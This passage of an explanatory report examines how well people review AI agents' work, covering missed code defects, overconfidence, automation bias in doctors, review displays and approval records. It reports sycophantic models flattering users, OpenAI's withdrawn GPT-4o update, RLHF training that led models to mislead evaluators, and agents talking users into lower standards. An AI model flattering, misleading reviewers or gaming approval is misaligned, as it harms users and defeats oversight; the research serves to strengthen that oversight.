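| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Lists a member in only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
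| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% is an average over six faults that differed greatly in difficulty, and the pilot sessions did not reveal that difference. A different set of six faults could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

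### Where the checking stopped

In the refund task, the agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. Three possible tests show how a person could check it and still miss the fault:

| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of €40 | €40 | €40 |
| An approved charge of €40 and a cancelled one of €25 | €40 | €40 |
| An approved charge of €40 and a refund of €40 | €0 | €40 |

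Somebody who ran only the first two could reasonably feel that they had checked the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got. In 65, participants went beyond the required automated checks. In 40, they examined a risk that came from the job's own requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 and fixed it in 26. Participants fixed two more faults without such a targeted check.

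| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk unrelated to the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the fault another way | 2 |

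In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant stopped before examining any relevant risk. Most of these participants did check something. One ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what those were. A participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't test one of the requirements, tested that requirement, and saw the code fail.

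The five people who overlooked evidence they had produced themselves are harder to help. In the refund task, this would mean running the third test, seeing €40 and moving on. Requiring reviewers to run more tests wouldn't prevent that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a related problem in which people who read a computer-operating agent's list of steps missed small errors with large effects.

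Participants improved with practice, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The share who did extra checking hardly changed (92% and 91%), but the share who recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%. Seeing the first-round results probably helped. After failing a job they thought was right, one participant suspected a trap in the later ones and checked more thoroughly. Reviewers at work often get no feedback on which of their approvals were wrong.

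### Judging a single line

Reading whole functions is slow, so some researchers have proposed that AI models write short assertions for people to review instead. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. For the web shop, an assertion might require that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid, which would stop the €40 refund on a €36 purchase.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could tell good assertions from bad ones. Participants received ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. They could assume that the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion was too.

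They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

The hardest case involved a function that lists the items two lists have in common, each item once. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the answer is a single 1. The faulty assertion gave the answer as 1, 1, keeping the duplicate from the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

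Kaufman and Murali suggest two explanations. People may be inclined to accept what an AI model writes, or showing that a statement is wrong may take more mental effort than confirming that it is right. Their second study, which asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, gives some support to the second explanation. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually looked for a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A reviewer who suspects nothing may therefore never look for one. The programmers relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and seven of those were wrong.

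Many of the assertions came with a plain-English comment, also written by an AI model. The comments didn't improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference could be chance, but participants did significantly worse with these incomplete comments than with exact ones. The incomplete comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The same could happen if an agent described its refund change accurately but left out one condition.

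The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models probably write fewer bad assertions, but people still have to recognise the ones that remain.

### Confidence and correctness

After each job, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. Participants answered 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

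Kaufman and Murali found the same pattern. Participants' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was right and whether they judged it correctly. A company that added a confidence rating to its approval records would therefore learn little about which approvals to doubt.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. In the coding experiment, participants rated their checking 4.14 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. But the ratings are useful only for comparing the same person's reviews, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones.

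Participants also spent longer on jobs where they fixed the silent defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on jobs where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to repair and still took longer to recognise a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds). A very quick approval is therefore a reason for some doubt, but a slow one can still be wrong, because the reviewer may have spent the time on the wrong risk.

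Participants who found the fault spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they spent more time reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate, measured by sensors, did not reliably predict whether a participant would find the fault.

### What developers believed about their speed

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools.

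The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, though the range of uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, so their error was about the effect of AI rather than about estimating time in general. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

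The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially.

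It is unclear whether developers have become better at judging AI's effect on their speed. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. These studies measured speed, not how many faults developers overlooked, but they give a company reason to be careful with a reviewer's impression that working with an agent is going well.

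### Skill and experience

Knowing the subject seems to help reviewers find defects. In the coding experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not detectably better at finding faults, or more thorough, than people who rarely did.

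The evidence on skill is mixed. Kaufman and Murali had more than twice as many participants and found no sign that programming experience or knowledge of Python predicted accuracy. Most of their participants knew Python at least moderately well, so the study may have had too few beginners to show a difference. The coding experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. Even its advanced group missed more than 40% of silent defects.

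### After a visible failure

A visible mistake can make people check an agent's next piece of work more carefully, but the effect apparently doesn't last long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a job with a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between.

If this holds outside the laboratory, a reviewer who has just seen the agent break the refund page will read its next change carefully, but a single clean change may end that caution. However, the second group had only six people, and the two groups had partly different jobs. The gap remained after adjusting for job difficulty, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those before one.

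### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Like the finance manager, doctors who consult an AI model about a diagnosis have to decide whether to accept something that looks finished. Medical researchers often attribute doctors' mistakes in this situation to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician,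 which summarises research for doctors.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the planted errors 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, the second group's in 76.1%. These figures include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about twice the overall difference. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. A follow-up by the same team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen warnings as a remedy.

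In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when they were given wrong suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Expertise protected these radiologists better than it did Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

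AI advice can still improve decisions on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, the doctors corrected 110 that had been wrong and changed 23 from right to wrong.

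The citations strongly affected whether the doctors changed their minds. The doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the convincing citations at random, so they can't show that the citations caused the switch. A doctor who was already starting to agree with CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Even so, the finance manager should be wary when an agent attaches a document that seems to justify a payment. Such evidence is useful when the payment is right, but it may also persuade the manager to ignore a well-founded doubt about a wrong one.

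### What an approval is worth

These results make it possible to estimate how much an approval says about a candidate. Let s be the share of candidates that are sound before review. Reviewers approve a share a of the sound ones and a share m of the defective ones. The share of approved candidates that are sound is then:

P(sound | approved) = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 code changes that pass their automated tests, and 90% of them are sound. Assume reviewers approve 95% of the sound changes and 61% of the defective ones, the latter being the rate at which participants in the coding experiment left silent defects in place. They would approve 855 sound changes and 61 defective ones, so 93.3% of the 916 approved changes would be sound.

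Before the review, the figure was 90%, so the approval added 3.3 percentage points. The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Sound before review | Sound ones approved | Defective ones approved | Sound among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 61% | 93.3% |
| 70% | 95% | 61% | 78.4% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 100% | 61% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 25% (refund task) | 97.2% |
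| 90% | 95% | 92% (overlapping classes) | 90.3% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% (Kaufman and Murali) | 92.9% |

The quality of the agent's work affects the last column most. If an agent is right 99% of the time, an approved change is very probably sound, but nearly all of its changes were sound before review. Catching more defects also makes a difference to the last column, while approving every sound candidate instead of 95% makes almost none. For 99% of approved changes to be sound when the agent is right 90% of the time, reviewers could approve at most 8.6% of the defective ones, and no group in the coding experiment came close to that rate.

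At the rates Kaufman and Murali measured (last row), reviewers would reject 235 sound changes and 49 defective ones out of 1,000, so about five of every six rejections would be wrong. Reviewers who are often told that their objections were unfounded may stop objecting.

The 61% is the least certain input. It comes from short jobs with planted faults, whereas a real pull request can run to hundreds of lines. One participant said the jobs felt low-stakes and that they would check more in serious work. On the other hand, two thirds of the jobs began with faulty code, which may have made participants more suspicious than a reviewer who rarely sees a fault. The sessions were also too short to show the effects of fatigue, and every job had a fixed right answer, unlike work where the user's wishes change along the way. The 61% also includes four attempts in which participants recognised the fault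 but failed to fix it. Reviewers who only had to approve or reject the code might have rejected it in those cases. That would lower the rate to 55% and raise the share of approved changes that are sound to 94.0%.

A second reviewer helps less than the average miss rate suggests, because some faults are hard for nearly everyone to find. At the rates in the experiment, two people separately reviewing each of the six jobs would both miss the fault about 41% of the time on average, compared with 37% if every fault had the average miss rate of 61%. For the overlapping classes, both would miss it 84% of the time.

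## When the user's own preference sets the standard

Every task in the studies of programmers and doctors had a right answer, so researchers could count the faults that they missed. Much of what people ask agents to do has no single right answer. If someone asks for a friendly email or a list of good restaurants, only that person can tell whether the result is what they wanted. Most work involves both taste and fact, and the user approves both with one click.

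### Three questions about one report

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks an agent for a two-page report on last year's refunds, to send to a bank with a loan application. The shop sold €500,000 worth of goods and refunded €45,000, or 9%. The agent overlooks €15,000 refunded by bank transfer, so it reports refunds of €30,000, or 6%. The owner finds the report short, confident and well laid out, and approves it.

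The owner's approval settles what the owner wanted or likes. Nobody can judge the report's length, tone and layout better than the owner, and an accountant who finds it too informal just has different taste.

Whether refunds were 6% or 9% is a question of fact, and the payment records settle it however well the owner knows the shop. But the owner can choose what to measure. If they counted only card refunds and labelled the figure that way, 6% would be correct.

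Because of the report, the bank may also lend on terms it would otherwise have refused, and the owner may struggle with the repayments next year. The owner can accept a risk to themselves if they know about it, but they can't accept one on the bank's behalf.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions among the ways an AI assistant can lead its user astray. In its example, someone wants to comment on a plan to clear a forest. The assistant could mislead them about what lives there, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a comment that doesn't express their view.

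### How far to defer to the user

The best argument for deferring to the user's preference is that the work would otherwise be judged by somebody else's taste. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering them, even when it is meant to help. The same applies to a human checker who keeps trying to improve a report its owner already likes.

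Users can also judge how much accuracy is worth to them. If the owner wanted only a rough idea of refunds for their own planning, they might reasonably accept a figure that is a few points off rather than pay someone to spend an hour checking it.

A preference can rest on a false belief. The owner likes the report partly because they think the 6% is right, and would probably reject it if they knew about the missing transfers. Sending it because the owner approved it would then go against what the owner wants. The agent may also have gotten the approval by presenting its work attractively, and the bank had no say in that approval.

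The user should have the final say on matters of taste, provided they know the relevant facts. They can decide how much checking an output needs for their own private use, but they can't decide what the records contain or waive a check that protects someone else.

The choice of reviewer also matters. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the standards that experts and ordinary users set for AI output. The users' role is mainly to judge clarity, format and tone, with less emphasis on technical correctness. A company that shows a report only to its client will therefore mostly learn whether it reads well.

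### Twelve people and a browser agent

The first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows how taste and fact mix in practice. Twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Each employee ran three assigned tasks at the same time.

| Task | Failed attempts | What went wrong | What the user had to decide |
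|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two | Whether to add side dishes |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes | Whether an incomplete list would do |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated the child's ticket price | Which day's prices to compare |

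The counts exclude attempts that timed out or hit technical errors. The counts also don't measure how often such agents fail in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent made a factual error by estimating the child's price. Three users noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different comparison: the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Each choice gives a different saving and could suit a particular family.

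The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent assumed that the family did live there, so it treated them as residents only where that took no extra click. The researchers accepted such default choices as correct unless the user had asked for something else. They might have found more failures if they had judged each result by what the user would have wanted.

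One person received five of the six tuna recipes, saw that one was missing and called the result "probably good enough". This attempt apparently isn't among the five failures, which seems right for someone choosing a snack. If the list were meant to warn people with a fish allergy, the missing recipe would matter a great deal, whatever the user thought.

### When the standard changes after the approval

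Several participants changed what they wanted once they saw results. Some added dishes after seeing the menu, and others switched to a different format. When the restaurant's website had technical problems, one person asked for a table comparing several vendors instead.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" for the way people's criteria change as they grade AI output. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them first wanted every item in a model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they required only that most items be proper nouns. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) likewise argues that people discover their criteria by working with the output, and it criticizes scoring tools that require all the criteria in advance.

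A user's standard can change without improving. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the possibility that people are only reacting to the examples in front of them. Some earlier concerns came up less often once people saw real output, perhaps because it narrowed their attention. The shop's owner might likewise read a confident two-page report and forget that they wanted monthly figures.

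Suppose the owner approves the report on Monday, and the system is due to send it on Friday. On Wednesday the owner sees another shop's report with a month-by-month table and wants one too. Nobody has edited the report, so its digest still matches. The approval hasn't expired either, so the gate would let the system send the report without the table.

Monday's approval correctly recorded what the owner wanted that day, but it is no longer a good reason to send the report. Software can't detect that the owner has changed their mind, so the owner has to withdraw the approval. The system can make this more likely by asking again shortly before sending. It can also store the owner's criteria with their own digest, so that editing the criteria flags every approval given under the old ones.

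What should happen next depends on why the owner now judges the report differently. If they want a table, they can wait for a new version or decide that the old one will do. If they have found out about the missing transfers, their standard is the same but they know more. The approval was based on an error, so the system should cancel it, and anyone who has received the report needs a correction. If the owner has become less demanding, earlier approvals can stand, but a draft they rejected last week may be worth reviewing again.

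The record should also show who proposed changing the standard. A user who accepts an estimated ticket price may have decided that an estimate is enough, or may have given up. If the agent suggested lowering the standard, a later reader needs to know that, because an agent could otherwise get its failures recorded as successes by persuading users to accept less.

### How people rate flattering answers

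Agents can also influence what people like. Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when honest criticism would serve them better.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. This also harms the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the chatbot.

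Some effects of sycophantic AI take time to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people. In one, which lasted three weeks, people who used sycophantic AI came to report lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose a response style, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Wanting to feel understood is reasonable, and users are the authority on whether they did, but their choice isn't evidence that the advice was good.

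Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. Under repeated pressure to accept wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without special instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

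The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so none of these people saw a wrong answer and preferred it. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement.

People notice heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They recognised the increase in sycophancy, and in most conditions they found the most flattering responses less warm than moderately supportive ones. Naveed and Fain's openly sycophantic versions likewise scored no better than the version without special instructions. But that version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, on tests where 50% would be neutral. Mild flattery may therefore be harder to guard against.

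### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The training had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

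Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update was itself a review gate. OpenAI had good evidence that users liked the model and gave that evidence more weight than testers' doubts about the model's behavior. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests look good, and to giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. It still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, although a thumbs-up is harder to interpret.

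### Ratings before and after the result

One way to test a rating is to ask for it again once the person knows the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with 200 people in a simulated online shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

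Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. During training, an AI model gave the ratings in place of humans, but people took part in the test.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
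| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

Feedback from real users is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

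Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these cases. Elsewhere in the study, people who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote things like "it wasn't me". People can often tell that a message doesn't sound like them, but not that a belief they still hold is false.

### Training a model to win approval

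Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can widen the gap between approval and correctness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model so that its answers get higher ratings from people or from a program that imitates those ratings. After the model was trained this way, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

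Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. After one form of training, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about texts, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of faulty programs, up from 29.6%. Some of the faulty programs were harder to read than before, yet passed every test the evaluators wrote.

A later examination of the code weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the program scoring the answers never saw the texts they were about. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each text, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately,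 to imitate realistic conditions for evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, partly by switching to a newer model, and accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, which had been given truncated descriptions for about a third of its tasks. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF produces the effect.

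Their criticism also applies in practice to anyone who reviews the refund report without the payment records. Like the scoring program, that person can reward only what sounds convincing.

### What to record when the approval is a matter of taste

If the record contains only "approved by the owner", the bank could reasonably assume that the owner had checked the figures. A better record might look like this, with the digests shortened to d1 and c1:

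```
{ "candidate": "d1",
  "approver": "shop-owner",
  "approved_for": ["length", "tone", "layout"],
  "criteria": "c1",
  "figures_checked_by": null,
  "others_affected": ["bank"] }
```

The empty field matters most because it shows that nobody has verified the figures. The gate can then let the owner keep the report for private use, but block it from being sent to the bank until someone has checked it against the payment records and entered their name and evidence in the field. The owner shouldn't fill in the field just because they feel sure, since confidence was a poor guide even on tasks with a right answer.

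An approval based on taste still needs the candidate's digest, because the user may not notice if a different candidate is substituted. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Each person was secretly shown the answer they had rejected on four of the explanation pages. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

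The owner would probably remember their own report better than these people remembered a stranger's text, but comparing digests is still safer than asking the owner a week later whether this is the version they liked.

Wu's result also supports Wu's recommendation to write down the criteria before the decision, because people can invent reasons afterwards. Because of criteria drift, the first list will often be incomplete, so the system should keep that list and add later changes with their dates instead of overwriting it.

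When someone corrects the refund rate to 9%, the owner has to approve the new version. The owner may like it less, and can ask for a different layout or decide not to apply for the loan.

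## What different review displays do to accuracy

Somebody still has to check the figures in the shop's refund report. Reading the agent's full log means going through every click and search, and the people who supervised the browser agent missed small errors even with such a log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes two further studies of shorter displays, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

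### Flowchart, citations or specification

In one study, participants imagined returning to a task that an agent had finished and decided whether its answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information to decide, which the researchers counted as the right response for some tasks. Each participant tried three displays, all linked to highlighted screenshots.

The flowchart showed the agent's actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short text justifying the answer, with phrases linked to the matching screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick next to each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the refund report, a requirement might be "covers the whole year" and an assumption might be "counts only card refunds".

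| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.13% (9 of 23) | 91.67% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52.17% (12 of 23) | 83.33% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65.22% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 seconds |

Reviewers were most accurate with the specification but took longest with it. Its lead over the flowchart on wrong answers comes from only six judgments. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot.

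### Why a sensible plan is weak evidence

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

The refund report shows why comparing the agent's plan with what the reviewer would have done is a poor test. A sensible plan would be to export last year's refunds, add them up and divide by sales. That plan looks the same whether or not the export includes bank transfers. The comparison can reveal a missing step, and some participants found errors that way, but it can't reveal that the agent carried out a sensible step badly.

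A summary can hide such a step because it gives the step's purpose without the details. "Exported last year's refunds" could replace a log entry showing that the agent selected only card payments. "Looked up ticket prices" could describe either a price the agent found on the aquarium's website or one it estimated.

Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. A participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display contained the information they would have relied on. Screenshots show the pages the agent visited, but not a better source it never opened. Participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one praised the specification for showing this.

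An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests that some earlier studies found no benefit because the explanations didn't reduce the effort of checking enough. In the paper's experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help. Written turn-by-turn directions didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). Following such directions through a maze also takes effort. For the refund report, a link to the payment records would probably help more than a paragraph about how the agent calculated the total.

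Changing the display format may not prevent the errors that wrong AI suggestions cause. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions led to more wrong decisions whether they came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With only a label, tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and online workers in 76%.

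### A faster display that found no more errors

The last study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display that combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Symbols showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and had to answer yes or no.

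The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and old displays, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. With s about 61.7 seconds and J about 0.97, g is 0.97 × (−41.2) / 61.7, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

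| | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time per task, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, instead of 35. The study's breakdown implies that the gain came from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. The new display helped them find errors sooner, but they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

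It also made them more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted. The researchers suspect the green ticks contributed. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. A payment screen can take the amount directly from the payment, but somebody has to judge whether a report "covers all refunds".

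These estimates are very imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain. The interval for the effect on confidence in wrongly accepted answers runs from 0.01 to 1.88. A study this small can show how people make mistakes and may detect a very large effect, but it can't show that a display makes no difference to accuracy. Many participants also did the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

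### Results from 106 experiments

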